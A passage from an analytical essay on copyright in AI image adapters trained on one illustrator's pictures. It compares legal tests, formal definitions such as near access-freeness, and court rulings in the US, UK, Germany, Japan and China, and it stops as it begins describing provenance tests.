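| Pim in a boat | Good claim | Strongest claim | Depends how one describes the subject |
| Blend of three works | Possible claim for each element | Better if the works form a series | Perhaps for each element, not for the whole |
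| Near copy | Infringes | Infringes | Yes |

The harbour picture shares only palette and line with hers. To win, she would have to persuade a court that those features together are expression and that the court may look for them across 40 works. A similar argument by Maya Hayuk against Starbucks failed. Under Buccafusco's rule, her claim would fail because the harbour is a new subject. He imagines Claude Monet selling the copyright in his first Impressionist painting of waterlilies. The buyer might have been able to stop Monet from painting very similar waterlilies, but not from painting roses or orchids in the same manner.

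The cottage is more difficult because the adapter has six versions to learn from. If the output repeats the bend of the tree and the curve of the path from one of them, the illustrator has a good claim. But the adapter may produce a typical snow cottage that resembles all six moderately and none closely. Aggregation would help her most in that case, particularly if she had published the six as one book. Repeating the layout doesn't count against her, because originality depends on whether she took it from somebody else. Buccafusco's rule gives the user no defence based on subject, but the illustrator would still have to match the output to the form of one specific picture.

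With Pim, the artist can point to any one of the 15 pictures for the torn ear, coat and whistle. A fox in a coat is a stock figure, so her claim depends on those details. The other 14 pictures help her show that he is recognisable wherever he appears, as the Ninth Circuit required in the Batmobile case. Buccafusco's rule is hard to apply because the subject could be Pim, whom she has drawn, or Pim rowing, which she hasn't. His article mentions J. K. Rowling's exclusive right to new Harry Potter stories without disputing it, and argues only that painters should not get similar control over every subject they might apply a style to. The new pose is therefore unlikely to protect the user.

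The blend takes one element from each of three pictures. A court that compared the blend with each picture separately would ask whether each element was original and important enough to count. The moon with a keyhole might qualify, but the staircase of books might not, since many illustrators have drawn one. Adding the three together would make the copying look more substantial, but the *Seinfeld* quiz-book decision suggests that this argument is stronger for a continuous series than for unrelated works. Buccafusco objects to letting an artist claim the unoccupied space between her works. The objection is good if the blend merely looks like something she might have made next, but weaker if the keyhole moon is recognisably hers.

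The near copy infringes under all three methods, and changing a few stars would not alter that. The methods also give broadly the same result for the harbour. They can give different results for the cottage, Pim and the blend, though all five images came from the same weights.

### Why the weights contain no legal line

A court would judge the cottage by comparing two pictures, whereas training adjusts one set of added weights to reduce the average error over all 40 pictures. The result is a distribution, meaning a set of probabilities for the images that the model might produce. No part of the file corresponds to one illustration. The weights that help draw Pim's coat may also help draw the snow, so deleting protected expression could also damage the model's ability to draw unprotected elements.

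Originality also depends on facts that are not in the file. Suppose the illustrator either invented Pim or took him, torn ear and all, from a children's book whose copyright expired long ago. The 40 pictures could be identical in both cases, and the same training run would then produce identical weights. But Pim's appearance would be her protected expression only if she had invented him, and otherwise anyone could use it. No procedure that examines only the weights could tell these cases apart, however well researchers come to understand the network. Nor could it distinguish independent creation from copying. In *Feist v. Rural* (1991), the Supreme Court gave the example of two poets who compose identical poems without knowing of each other, and said that both poems are original.

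The output depends on the weights and also on the prompt, random starting point and adapter strength that the user chooses. Wu and colleagues found that a prompt that repeats a training caption can produce near copies that an empty prompt does not. A label such as "style only" might therefore be accurate for only some users' images. We can, however, reasonably say how often a file produces near copies under stated conditions.

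Finally, substantial similarity depends partly on how people see pictures. In *Arnstein v. Porter* (1946), the Second Circuit asked whether the defendant had taken so much of what pleases a lay audience that he had wrongfully appropriated something of the claimant's. The training loss instead measures squared error. Pim's torn ear covers very few pixels but may be what makes him recognisable, while a change to the whole sky may hardly matter to viewers. What viewers notice can also change as they get used to a convention. Nelson Goodman, whom Sobel quotes, suggested that pictures may seem realistic to us because we are familiar with how they represent things. A court could then overlook a stylised feature that viewers a century earlier would have found striking.

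Someone can still calculate a useful estimate about an output, but only by using information from outside the weights, such as other works, other models or people's judgements. Several researchers have tried to define what such an estimate should measure.

### Near access-freeness

Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023), in *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*, start from the rule that accidental similarity is not infringement. They compare a model with a "safe" model that never had access to a given work, C. If the two are almost equally likely to produce something similar to C, access to C made little difference.

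In their definition, a model p is k-near access-free if, for every protected work C and every prompt x,

Δ( p(·|x) ‖ safe_C(·|x) ) ≤ k

Here Δ measures how far the model's distribution is from the safe model's. In the strictest version, it is the largest value of log₂[p(y|x) / safe_C(y|x)] over all outputs y that p can produce. If V_C is the event that an output is substantially similar to C, it follows that

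p(V_C|x) ≤ 2ᵏ · safe_C(V_C|x)

If k is 3, for example, the model is at most eight times as likely as the safe model to produce something similar to C. The safe model should have only a tiny chance of reproducing a detailed picture by accident, so eight times that chance is still tiny.

Training a separate safe model for every work would take a lot of compute, so Vyas and colleagues propose splitting the training data in two and training a model on each half, q₁ and q₂. If each work appears in only one half, the model trained on the other half is safe for it. Vyas and colleagues then combine the two into a model that gives each output a probability proportional to the smaller of q₁(y|x) and q₂(y|x). An image that only one model has memorised becomes very unlikely, while images that both would produce can still appear.

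The guarantee depends on how much the two models overlap. Total variation distance (TV) ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap, and the combined model is at most 1/(1 − TV) times as likely as the safe model to copy. That factor is 2 when TV is 0.5 and 100 when TV is 0.99. In a demonstration on a standard dataset of tiny images, Vyas and colleagues added many copies of one image to one half of the data and many copies of another image to the other half. The model trained on each half reproduced the image added to that half. A related method, which rejects outputs that are much more likely under the full model than under either half's model, guarded against copies of both images.

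This might work well for two of the illustrator's five images, the harbour and the near copy. If the trainer splits her pictures into two sets of 20, both models can learn her palette and line, so the harbour can still be generated. The near copy becomes unlikely if only one set contains the original. But 20 pictures may be too few for the two models to overlap much, which would weaken the guarantee. The base model may also have been trained on the pictures already, in which case neither model is safe.

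Pim is a deeper problem because he appears in 15 pictures. Both halves will probably contain him, so both models can learn to draw him, and the method then treats him as common material. Vyas and colleagues recognise that works with shared protected content must be left out together, and suggest grouping them by content or by author. But if the trainer groups all 40 pictures by author, the safe model is just the base model without the adapter, and the method will tend to suppress the artist's style along with Pim.

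So someone has to decide what counts as one work before the calculation starts. Vyas and colleagues treat each artwork, rather than the artist's collected works, as one work, on the grounds that nobody can copyright style or ideas. This is reasonable, but it assumes an answer to the question on which Sobel and Buccafusco disagree.

*Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (2025) proves that a model can satisfy the definition and still enable verbatim copying. The definition protects against copying from a single prompt that is independent of the training data, but not from many prompts, or even from one prompt derived from a work's unprotected ideas. This matters for an adapter because users normally make many attempts, and a description such as "a fox postman delivering a letter at night" contains only ideas.

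### The objection that copyright is not privacy

Near access-freeness resembles differential privacy, a standard way to protect people whose records are in a dataset. A training method A is differentially private if replacing one example hardly changes the probability of any result E:

P[A(S) ∈ E] ≤ e^α · P[A(S′) ∈ E] + β

S and S′ are datasets that differ in one example, and α and β are small. Elkin-Koren and colleagues object that both definitions limit a work's influence on the model, while copyright allows a great deal of influence.

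They argue that such tests would block too much, because a filter based on influence could suppress lawful uses. A new picture may lawfully draw heavily on an old one if the old one's copyright has expired, or if the new one takes only ideas or facts, copies a trivial amount or is a fair use. In *Nash v. CBS*, for example, CBS was allowed to use a writer's theory and evidence that the gangster John Dillinger survived his reported death, because the court treated them as facts, which copyright does not protect.

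The tests would also allow too much, because protected expression can reach a model indirectly. Andy Warhol made 16 works from Lynn Goldsmith's photograph of Prince, and a model trained only on those works could reproduce Goldsmith's expression. Similarly, if someone trained an adapter on fan drawings of Pim, leaving out the illustrator's own pictures would make no difference, so the test would wrongly classify the result as independent of her.

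Elkin-Koren and colleagues consider whether a better safe model could solve the first problem by training on C but learning only what the law allows, such as how to parody it. However, the final model must stay close to every safe model at once. If one safe model can produce the parody but another has learned nothing from C, the second will give the parody a very low probability, and so must the final model. All the safe models would therefore need to treat C in much the same way, and somebody would first have to work out which influences were lawful. A model that ignores its training data and always produces the same original picture can also fail the test, because the safe models may be unlikely to produce that picture.

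These are strong arguments against using near access-freeness as a definition of infringement, but Vyas and colleagues do not claim that it is one. They themselves distinguish copyright from privacy, say that their method cannot guarantee the absence of infringement in all settings, and leave open whether courts would adopt it. *Blameless Users in a Clean Room* calls the idea that copyright can be reduced to privacy a straw man, and argues that anyone writing a formal definition must choose in which direction to err. A company that wants to avoid near copies may accept a filter that also blocks some lawful images, but a court deciding whether someone is liable cannot tolerate such errors as easily.

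### Measuring how generic an element is

Elkin-Koren and colleagues would rather use computers to measure the originality of each element. Hacohen and colleagues, who include three of the same researchers, develop this idea. Generative models tend to reproduce patterns that are common in their training data, so how readily a model reproduces an element might indicate whether it is generic. Courts would then protect common elements narrowly and rare ones broadly.

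In one experiment, a diffusion model was trained from scratch on 10,000 pictures containing either 2 or 10 circles. Some of the 1,000 images it generated had other numbers of circles, but 2 and 10 appeared more often. In another experiment, Stable Diffusion filled in masked parts of pictures. When the masked part was a dog on a bench, it filled the gap with more of the bench. When the masked part was the apple in front of the man's face in René Magritte's *The Son of Man*, it mostly painted a man's face, even when the prompt named the painting.

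The apple illustrates what the method could contribute. It is an unexpected choice, and a low score for it would support the view that Magritte had added something original. But something can be rare without being original. Dogs on benches are rarer than empty benches, yet nobody owns the idea of a dog on a bench. A familiar phrase can also get a low score. In one experiment, GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, completed "put words in someone's" with "mouth" at a probability of 0.74. After "play it by", however, it gave "yourself" a higher probability than "ear", although "play it by ear" is an equally familiar idiom that anyone may use. Hacohen and colleagues consider their findings consistent with copyright law, but this result shows that a low score can simply reflect a gap in what the model has learned.

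Popular works create another problem. The pictures that *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* recovered from Stable Diffusion had usually appeared many times in its training data. A famous film poster may be one of these common images, but it is still under copyright even if many websites have copied it. Hacohen and colleagues say that memorising what is common in a dataset is likely to be lawful if the dataset accurately reflects the culture, and that developers may need to remove duplicates and pirated material first. Removing them would help with exact copies, but much less with thousands of imitations and fan drawings of the same character.

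For the illustrator's case, the measurement would have to use a model that had not been fine-tuned on her work. Pim's torn ear would score as ordinary under her adapter, because it appears in 15 of the 40 training pictures. A comparison model trained on a broad collection of other people's illustrations with known dates could help show whether bent trees over snowy cottages were common before she drew hers. The comparison would work less well for her line, because someone would first have to describe the line precisely enough to measure it. Hacohen and colleagues present the score as evidence for a court to weigh rather than a test of infringement, which seems about right.

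### Whether the output needed the work

In *Creative Ownership in the Age of AI*, Liang and Lu (2026) propose a test for infringement based on dependence rather than resemblance. Under their definition, an output infringes a work if the model could not have generated that output without the work in its training data. They offer the test as a complement to existing law, which they think fits generative AI badly because a model can imitate an author closely without copying any identifiable text.

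They represent each work as a point in a space with d coordinates, and a generator g as a rule that turns a set of works C into the set of outputs it can produce. The generator must satisfy three conditions:

- It can reproduce every work in C.
- Adding works never removes an output.
- Running it again on its own outputs produces nothing new.

The outputs that infringe a particular work c are then

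g(C) \ g(C \ {c})

which means everything the generator can make with c but not without it. An output is permissible if the generator could still make it after the removal of any one work.

One simple generator makes blends of existing works, which are the points lying between them. With only two works, every output depends on at least one of them, so none is permissible. Liang and Lu prove that this generator always has some permissible output once there are at least d + 2 works, where d is the number of features used to describe each work. For 40 illustrations, this guarantees a permissible output only if d is 38 or less. With 39 or more features, the illustrations will normally be independent enough that every blend depends on at least one of them, so none is permissible. The verdict on the harbour could thus change with the number of features used, and the theory gives no rule for choosing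 that number.

Their main theorem shows that as a collection grows very large, the permissible share of what a generator can make approaches 100% if new works only gradually extend existing ones and extreme novelty is rare. This is because there are eventually so many similar works that no single one is essential. If major breakthroughs keep occurring, a substantial share can remain off limits. Under this test, an artist in a crowded genre would therefore lose most of her protection, while a highly unusual artist could keep hers.

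The three conditions simplify the mathematics but do not describe real adapters well. Adapters rarely reproduce most of their training pictures. Adding works can also remove outputs, since models copy less as their training sets grow. More seriously, the test can allow obvious copying. If the illustrator had painted two almost identical versions of Pim's night delivery, removing either would leave the other, and the test would allow a near copy of both.

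Liang and Lu extend the test to groups of works, which would fix this example. But if the group contains all 40 illustrations, the harbour image will probably infringe too, unless the base model could already imitate the artist. They prove that protecting larger groups can only shrink the permissible set. Because somebody has to choose the groups, their theory clarifies the disagreement over aggregation but can't resolve it.

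They also show that if an output depends on an existing work and someone adds that output to the collection, the permissible set grows, because the generator now has a second way to produce the same result. This should worry artists, since an imitator could publish many infringing pictures and make later imitations permissible. Ordinary copyright law does not allow this, because a copy of a copy can still infringe the original.

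The test is more useful for investigating copying in fact. Liang and Lu suggest retraining the model without the disputed work, estimating the effect of removing it, or comparing the output with that of independent models trained without it. If the keyhole moon consistently disappears when the trainer leaves out one illustration, that is good evidence that the adapter drew on that illustration. A court would still have to decide whether the keyhole moon was the illustrator's expression.

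## The law on training with one artist's works and on the adapter file

Training an adapter on an illustrator's 40 pictures involves copying them whole, so the trainer needs her permission or a legal exception. This is true even if the trainer then generates only harbours in her palette and line, although she probably has no claim against those images.

The American company Ross Intelligence lost a copyright case over its training data in September 2026, although its product never showed users anything it had copied. Ross built a search engine that answered legal questions with passages from judges' opinions, which have no copyright. To train it, Ross used about 25,000 memos, each pairing a legal question with four to six passages of varying relevance. The contractors who wrote the memos took thousands of the questions from headnotes, the short summaries of legal points that Thomson Reuters's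 editors write for its research service, Westlaw. In *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH; West Publishing Corp v. Ross Intelligence Inc*, Judge Montgomery-Reeves (2026) held for the Third Circuit that the headnotes were original enough for copyright and that Ross's use of them was not fair.

*Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence*, from ChatGPT Is Eating the World, lists the questions in the appeal, including whether fair use protects training for a system that "produced only non-infringing outputs". Ross lost anyway, so non-infringing output is not a complete defence to a claim about training. A provenance check can therefore support such a claim even if nobody has ever generated an infringing image.

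An artist who makes such a claim may also have to show where the training happened, because a country's copyright law generally applies only to copying within its borders. Getty Images, which licenses photographs, sued Stability AI in London over Stable Diffusion but withdrew its claim about training during the trial. Tobitt (2025) reported in *Press Gazette* that Getty admitted it had no evidence that the training took place in the United Kingdom. Testing an adapter may show whose pictures it learned from, but it won't show where the training took place, which matters because countries treat training very differently.

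### Japan's exception for training

Japan has one of the world's broadest exceptions for training. Article 30-4 of its Copyright Act lets anyone use a work, in any way and as far as necessary, if the purpose is neither to enjoy "the thoughts or sentiments expressed in that work" nor to let somebody else enjoy them. The article gives data analysis as an example. The law professor Ueno explains in *‘General Understanding’ on AI and Copyright in Japan* that the exception covers commercial use, owners cannot opt out, and the person doing the analysis does not need a lawful copy.

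In March 2024 a government subcommittee that included Ueno published the General Understanding, guidance on how its members think the Act applies to AI. Courts are free to disagree with it. The subcommittee concluded that Article 30-4 does not apply if there is a purpose of enjoyment alongside the analysis. In one of its examples, which closely resembles making an adapter, somebody trains an existing model further, intending it to output all or part of the original expression in the new training works. The subcommittee added that further training on a small amount of data may sometimes fall outside the exception even without that intention.

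The guidance also covers fine-tuning a model on a few works by one creator. The subcommittee observed that such works may share creative expression as well as a style. A trainer who copies them so that the model will output this shared expression has a purpose of enjoyment and loses the exception. An adapter meant to draw Pim, the illustrator's fox postman, would therefore fall outside Article 30-4, while one meant only to pick up her palette and line could stay within it. Two people could train on the same 40 pictures for different purposes and get nearly identical files, but only one of them might have infringed.

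Purpose is hard to prove, and the subcommittee was cautious about inferring it from what a model produces. In its view, a generated picture that shares original expression with a training picture is not normally enough, but it can be one factor if such pictures appear "remarkably frequently". Ueno reports that he objected to an earlier draft without the word "remarkably", because companies might have felt obliged to prevent any frequent overlap. Adapters rarely produced near copies in Wu and colleagues' tests, so this standard would favor the trainers of most single-artist adapters if near copies were the only concern. But an adapter that gives Pim his torn ear and patched coat whenever someone types his name would be fairly good evidence of what its trainer wanted.

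Some Japanese lawyers think the exclusion is a mistake. The Act lists data analysis as an example of use without enjoyment, so they argue that analysis must always qualify, even if the trainer has other aims. Ueno answers that Article 47-5 already deals with services that analyse works and then show small parts of them. Its separate conditions for showing the originals would make little sense if Article 30-4 already allowed training for that purpose. Article 47-5 is unlikely to cover the Pim adapter, because it permits only minor use that is incidental to a service such as search, and drawing Pim would be the file's main purpose.

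Article 30-4 also does not apply if the use would "unreasonably prejudice the interests of the copyright owner", a phrase much like the one the Berne Convention uses to restrict exceptions to copying. The subcommittee argued at length over whether this limit covers training that targets one creator. Ueno's examples are models that are trained only on Studio Ghibli's films, Akira Toriyama's manga, the Beatles' music or Van Gogh's paintings and then produce large amounts of new material in the same style.

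Most subcommittee members thought that such a model does not unreasonably prejudice the owner if its output shares only ideas with the originals, even when people use the output instead of the creator's work. A minority thought that an owner's interests can include more than freedom from infringement, so losing customers to the model might count as prejudice. After repeated revisions, the subcommittee printed this minority opinion in the main text and attributed it to "a certain number" of members. According to Ueno, this is the only minority view in the guidance that appears in the main text rather than in a footnote.

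Ueno sides with the majority. He argues that competition from work that shares only ideas does not harm an interest that copyright protects. He compares the model to a new program that a company writes after studying a rival's software. Everyone agrees that Article 30-4 allows the study, and nobody would withdraw the exception because the new program took the rival's customers. He also fears that the minority's reading would discourage people from developing specialised models.

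The comparison with software is good because it shows that Japan already accepts some copying that leads to competition. The first argument is weaker because it assumes the point in dispute. The minority accepts that the output does not infringe, but asks whether a person may copy an artist's pictures without permission in order to replace her. A legislature could sensibly let people imitate her style while requiring them to pay for the copies used to automate the imitation.

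Everyone on the subcommittee accepted one case of unreasonable prejudice, which is copying a database that its owner sells in a form designed for analysis. A July 2024 checklist from Japan's Agency for Cultural Affairs encourages the hope that an illustrator could stop unlicensed training by selling her pictures as a training set. Ueno thinks this is misleading, because the protection would cover only the creative selection or arrangement of the database. Somebody who collected a few of her pictures from the web would not necessarily have copied that selection or arrangement, and she could not use the database right to protect the individual pictures.

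Under Japanese law, an output infringes only if it also depends on the earlier work, a requirement close to what American lawyers call copying in fact. Under the guidance, courts can generally presume dependence if the model was trained on the work, even when the user had never heard of it. A provenance check could therefore settle this part of a claim against a user, though the presumption might not apply if technical safeguards prevent the model from generating the work's expression.

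### Two Chinese rulings on LoRA adapters

Courts in China have ruled on LoRA adapters directly. The first case concerned a platform in Hangzhou where users could upload pictures, train an adapter on them and share it. Some users had made adapters of Ultraman, a Japanese superhero, which others could use to generate new pictures of him. A company that held the Chinese rights to the character sued the platform. The Hangzhou Internet Court ruled against the platform, and the Hangzhou Intermediate People's Court affirmed the decision on 30 December 2024.

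The platform had not chosen the pictures or trained the adapters itself, but the courts held it liable for helping its users to infringe. They reasoned that Ultraman was famous, the adapters were easy to notice, and the platform earned money from the service without taking reasonable steps to prevent infringement. They were more tolerant of training in general, and suggested that it could be lawful if the developer does not aim to use a work's original expression and does not unreasonably harm its owner. This reasoning is similar to the Japanese guidance. The courts awarded only 30,000 yuan, or about $4,000.

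In the second case, decided in Shanghai on 3 November 2025, a user had trained an adapter on pictures of Medusa, a character in the fantasy series *Battle Through the Heavens*. The court held the user liable for copying the pictures to train the adapter, but held that the platform was not liable.

The results for the two platforms differ, but the rulings do not necessarily conflict. A person who copies pictures is responsible for the copying, while a Chinese platform normally shares responsibility for what its users do only if it knew or should have known about the infringement and failed to act. A site that promotes adapters of a famous character is therefore more likely to be liable than one that stores files and removes them when the owner complains. The artist may still prefer to sue the platform, because it is easier to find than an anonymous user and can take the file down.

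The Shanghai ruling matters more for provenance, because the user's liability rested on the training copies. If another court followed it, an artist could win by proving that her pictures were in the training set, without finding an infringing output. But Ultraman and Medusa are characters with particular faces and costumes, and their adapters were made to reproduce them. A trainer who wanted only an illustrator's brushwork could use the Hangzhou courts' reasoning to argue that his purpose was different.

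### Whether the adapter file is a copy

An artist may be unable to find the person who trained an adapter, or that person may live in a country that allows the training. The adapter file is often easy to find on a model-sharing site. If the file is legally a copy of her pictures, everyone who downloads it makes another copy, and the site may be liable for distributing it. If it isn't, she can act only against the training or particular outputs. Courts in London and Munich reached different results on similar questions within a week of each other in November 2025.

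After dropping its claim about training, Getty pursued a claim for secondary infringement, which under British law includes importing or distributing infringing copies made by someone else. An imported article counts as an infringing copy if making it in the United Kingdom would have infringed copyright. According to Adde's *Getty Images v Stability AI* (2026), Getty argued that making Stable Diffusion's weights in the country would have infringed its rights in its photographs, so the weights were infringing copies wherever Stability had made them.

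The High Court accepted half of this argument. According to Wilkins's summary for the European Audiovisual Observatory, *High Court decision on the Getty Images (US) Inc. and Others* (2025), the judge was willing to treat something intangible, such as a downloaded model, as an article. But she held that an infringing copy must be a copy, and Stable Diffusion's weights did not contain or store reproductions of Getty's photographs. *Getty Images v. Stability AI* (Latham & Watkins, 2025) summarises the result as no "copies in the model".

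Getty got permission to appeal in December 2025. Tobitt reported that a High Court judge thought the meaning of "infringing copy" could have far-reaching consequences for AI models and software generally. The case reached the Court of Appeal in November 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*.

The appeal matters to anyone who relies on provenance checks in Britain. If Getty is right, an adapter trained abroad on an artist's pictures can be an infringing copy even if it has learned only how she lays on colour. She would need to prove only that the trainer used her pictures in a way that would have infringed copyright in Britain, and that whoever imported or distributed the file had reason to know this. If the High Court is right, evidence about the training set does little to show whether the file is an infringing copy, because a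 model can learn from a picture without storing it.

Getty's reading fits the statute's words about how an article was made, and it would stop people avoiding British law by training in a more permissive country. But it would also make an adapter that contains none of the artist's expression an infringing copy of her work, which is a strange result for a law meant to leave ideas free for anyone to use. The High Court's reading also seems better to me as a matter of ordinary language.

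The claimant in the Munich case, *GEMA v. OpenAI*, collects royalties for German songwriters. It showed that ChatGPT would reproduce the lyrics of nine well-known German songs in response to simple prompts. On 11 November 2025 the Munich Regional Court held that the model had memorised the lyrics and therefore contained copies of them. The lyrics existed only as numbers spread across the weights, but they still counted as copies because copyright also covers copies that people need a machine to perceive.

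German law has a text and data mining exception, based on an EU directive, that allows people to copy works to analyse them unless the owner has reserved that right. The court held that the exception did not cover the memorised lyrics, because analysis does not require a lasting copy of a song inside the model. It also held OpenAI, rather than the users who typed the prompts, responsible for the lyrics in ChatGPT's answers. The ruling comes from a trial court, and courts elsewhere in the EU do not have to follow it.

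The London and Munich rulings differ partly because the courts had different evidence. The High Court had found that Stable Diffusion stored none of Getty's photographs, while the Munich court had complete passages of lyrics as evidence. If a model readily produced a near copy, a British judge might decide that it did store something. The table shows how the two rulings, and Getty's argument on appeal, might apply to three adapters trained without permission on the illustrator's 40 pictures.

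| Approach | Adapter learned only palette and line | Adapter reliably draws Pim | Adapter can output a near copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| High Court in *Getty* | Not a copy | Probably not a copy | Uncertain |
| Getty's argument on appeal | Infringing copy | Infringing copy | Infringing copy |
| Munich court in *GEMA* | Not a copy | Arguably a copy | Copy of that picture |

The outcome in the middle column is the hardest to predict. An adapter can learn Pim's ear, coat and whistle from 15 pictures without being able to reproduce any one of the pictures. The Munich case concerned exact words, so a court would have to extend its reasoning to find that the adapter contains a copy of the character. That extension is plausible if the illustrator invented those details, because a short prompt reliably produces them and copying part of a work can infringe under EU law.

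Few adapters fit the last column, so under the Munich approach a typical adapter would be a copy of very few works in its corpus, perhaps none. Adapters trained on heavily repeated pictures could be copies of many more. Prompts also matter. The Munich court was able to attribute the lyrics to the model because the prompts were simple, but a defendant would have a stronger defence if the artist could reproduce her picture only by describing it in great detail.

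An adapter also differs from the complete models in these cases because it cannot produce a picture without a base model. It can probably still be a copy, since a compressed photograph is one even though it needs software to display it. But it is harder to prove that the adapter contains a copy, because a near copy in the output may come from the base model. The artist should therefore run the same prompts with and without the adapter. If the near copy appears both times, it is weak evidence of what the adapter file contains.

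American law also counts something as a copy if people can perceive the work in it "with the aid of a machine or device". In a May 2025 report on the training of generative AI, the U.S. Copyright Office said that a model's weights may infringe if they retain a substantial amount of a work's protected expression. This view is closer to the Munich court's approach than to Getty's argument, because it depends on what remains in the weights after training. The Office issued the report as a pre-publication version, and courts do not have to follow it.

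The issue is before a California court in *Andersen v. Stability AI*, a lawsuit over image generators that the illustrator Sarah Andersen and other artists filed in January 2023. In August 2024 Judge William Orrick found it plausible that the model itself infringes, and that distributing it amounts to distributing the artists' works. According to NYU JIPEL, a law journal, he noted that both theories depend on whether the AI systems contain the works in some form. He said he would return to the point at summary judgment.

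PayAuthors' *Judge Orrick pushes the class certification and summary judgment hearing* (2026) reports that the hearing is now set for 29 September 2027, after two extensions in 2026. The artists and the companies must submit their opening expert reports by 8 December 2026. Judge Orrick has not set a trial date, but he wrote that he does not expect to allow further delays. The copyright claims continue against Stability AI, Midjourney, DeviantArt and Runway, and the trademark-law claims continue against Midjourney alone.

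An adviser to the EU's highest court suggested in November 2026 that Google could be liable for infringing answers from its Gemini chatbot, according to Law360's *AI Developers Get Warning Shot With EU Google Opinion*. The opinion does not bind the court. If the judges follow it, an artist might have a claim against a company that runs an adapter as an online service, even if the file is not itself a copy.

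### Fair use of one artist's pictures

American law has no exception for training, so anyone who trains an adapter without permission has to rely on fair use. Courts consider the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, how much the defendant copied and the effect on the work's market. They call a use transformative if it gives the copied material a new purpose or character. In June 2025 two federal judges in California ruled that training language models on books was transformative and fair, but they disagreed sharply about the effect on the market.

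In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup considered the training of Claude, Anthropic's language model. The authors who sued did not allege that Claude had given users infringing copies of their books. Alsup rejected their argument that Claude would produce a flood of competing books. He compared it to a complaint that teaching schoolchildren to write well would lead to more competing works, and said that copyright does not protect authors from this kind of competition.

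Alsup held that downloading millions of pirated books and keeping them in a central library was not fair use, even if Anthropic later used some of them for training. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle the case, and a judge gave final approval in July 2026, according to Law360's *Anthropic's $1.5B Copyright Deal With Authors Gets Final OK*. A person who saves pictures from an artist's public website is in a better position on this point than one who gets them from a leaked collection of her subscribers' files.

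Judge Vince Chhabria took a different view of competition in *Kadrey v. Meta*. He agreed that training Llama, Meta's language model, was highly transformative, and repeated that style is not copyrightable. But he thought that training could still be unlawful through what he called market dilution, where a model fills the market with competing works, even if none is similar enough to the originals to infringe. He suggested that a model that can write endless biographies might not hurt a famous biography of Lyndon Johnson but could well hurt the lesser-known ones.

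The 13 authors lost because they had no evidence that this had happened to their books. According to PayAuthors' *Kadrey v. Meta* (2026), Chhabria said they had to win decisively on market harm because Meta's use was so transformative. Law360's *Meta AI Order Offers Novel Question For 9th Circ., Authors Say* reported that in June 2026 the authors asked him for permission to appeal, pointing out that judges had already disagreed on the question.

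The dilution argument makes style relevant to a claim about training, though not to a claim about outputs. An illustrator who cannot stop others from selling pictures of harbours in her style might still argue that thousands of such pictures make the training copies unfair. The objection to this argument is the one Ueno makes in Japan, that copyright should not count losses caused by the free use of ideas. The American statute is more favourable to the artist because it requires courts to consider the effect on the market for the work and does not specify that the effect must come from infringing copies.

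Her argument would also be stronger against an adapter than against a base model. Llama has many uses, from writing code to answering questions, and each of the 13 authors wrote only a tiny part of its training data. An adapter trained on one artist's work is used mainly to make pictures that look like hers, and nearly everything it adds to the base model comes from her work. In a footnote, Chhabria dealt separately with models built to produce works similar to those in their training data. His finding for Meta relied heavily on Llama's range of uses, so the maker of a single-artist adapter should not expect the same result.

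Proving the harm could still be difficult. If a publisher that used to pay the illustrator for new covers now generates them with the adapter, she loses income from pictures she has not made yet, but the fair use factor concerns the market for the pictures that the trainer copied. She would have better evidence if customers stopped licensing her existing pictures or stopped buying training licences from her. Hollie Mengert would also face the problem that her clients own some of the pictures, so the person who lost income may not be the one who holds the copyright.

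The Copyright Office's report supports the dilution theory. The Office thought that training a general model on a large and varied collection will often be transformative, but that training on a particular type of work to make new material for the same audience is at best modestly so. It also accepted that output in a similar style can harm the market for the originals, even though copyright does not protect style as such. This helps artists, but the Office acknowledged that it was entering uncharted territory, and Alsup's ruling a few weeks later shows that judges may disagree.

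The Third Circuit's ruling against Ross gives the market argument support from an appeals court, although on different facts. Ross advertised its service as an alternative to Westlaw at similar prices, and some law firms switched to it. Judge Montgomery-Reeves emphasised that Ross hoped to compete directly with Thomson Reuters and had used the headnotes for a highly similar purpose. Someone who sells illustrations made with an adapter competes with the artist at least as directly. He also sells the same kind of work that he copied, whereas Ross copied summaries of legal points and gave its users passages from judicial opinions.

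There are good reasons to be cautious about extending *Ross* to generative models. Ross's search engine retrieved existing text, and the Third Circuit stressed that the case did not involve generative AI, as Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* notes. A generative model can produce new expression, which is largely why Alsup and Chhabria found training transformative. *Ross* also does not bind courts in California, where many of the large AI cases are under way.

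Interest groups disagree about the ruling's importance. In *Fair Use Analysis in 'Thomson Reuters' Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*, written for the Copyright Alliance, which represents copyright owners, Madigan (2026) treats it as a warning to generative AI companies. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) criticises the court for doing fair use a disservice and misapplying the merger doctrine, under which copyright does not protect expression when there are very few ways to express an idea. The merger objection has some force for a one-sentence summary of a legal rule, but hardly any for a finished illustration, since there are countless ways to draw a fox postman.

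Cleary Gottlieb's *The Open Questions in U.S. Generative AI Copyright Litigation* identifies the critical question in the pending cases as whether the models promote new expression or substitute for the works they were trained on. Judges can have trouble deciding this because general models produce so many kinds of output. At an October 2026 hearing in the music publishers' case against Anthropic over song lyrics, the judge complained that she could not get clear answers about the categories of output at issue, according to Law360's *'I Can't Get An Answer'*. The maker of a single-artist adapter would have a harder time showing a wide range of uses, because people download the file to make pictures that resemble that artist's work.

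## How provenance checks detect the use of an artist's works

Liu and colleagues point out that people who share adapters rarely publish their training pictures. An artist who suspects that someone has trained a model on her work therefore usually has to test the finished model. Researchers have developed five families of tests, which differ in what the auditor (the person running the test) must have.

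| Test | What the auditor needs | What the auditor measures |
|---|---|---|
| Membership inference | One candidate picture, comparable unused pictures and usually the weights | The model's error on the candidate |
| Dataset inference | Many of the artist's works, comparable unused pictures and usually the weights | The difference between the two groups |
| Style auditing | The artist's works and the model's outputs | How closely the outputs match the artist's style |
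| Weight analysis | The adapter file and a library of adapters with known training sets | Which known adapters the file resembles |
| Marking | Works that the artist marked before publication, and the model's outputs | Whether the mark appears in the outputs |

### Error rates and rare cases

A test's true positive rate is the share of models trained on the artist's works that it flags. Its false positive rate is the share of all other models that it flags. In membership inference, the same rates apply to pictures instead of models.

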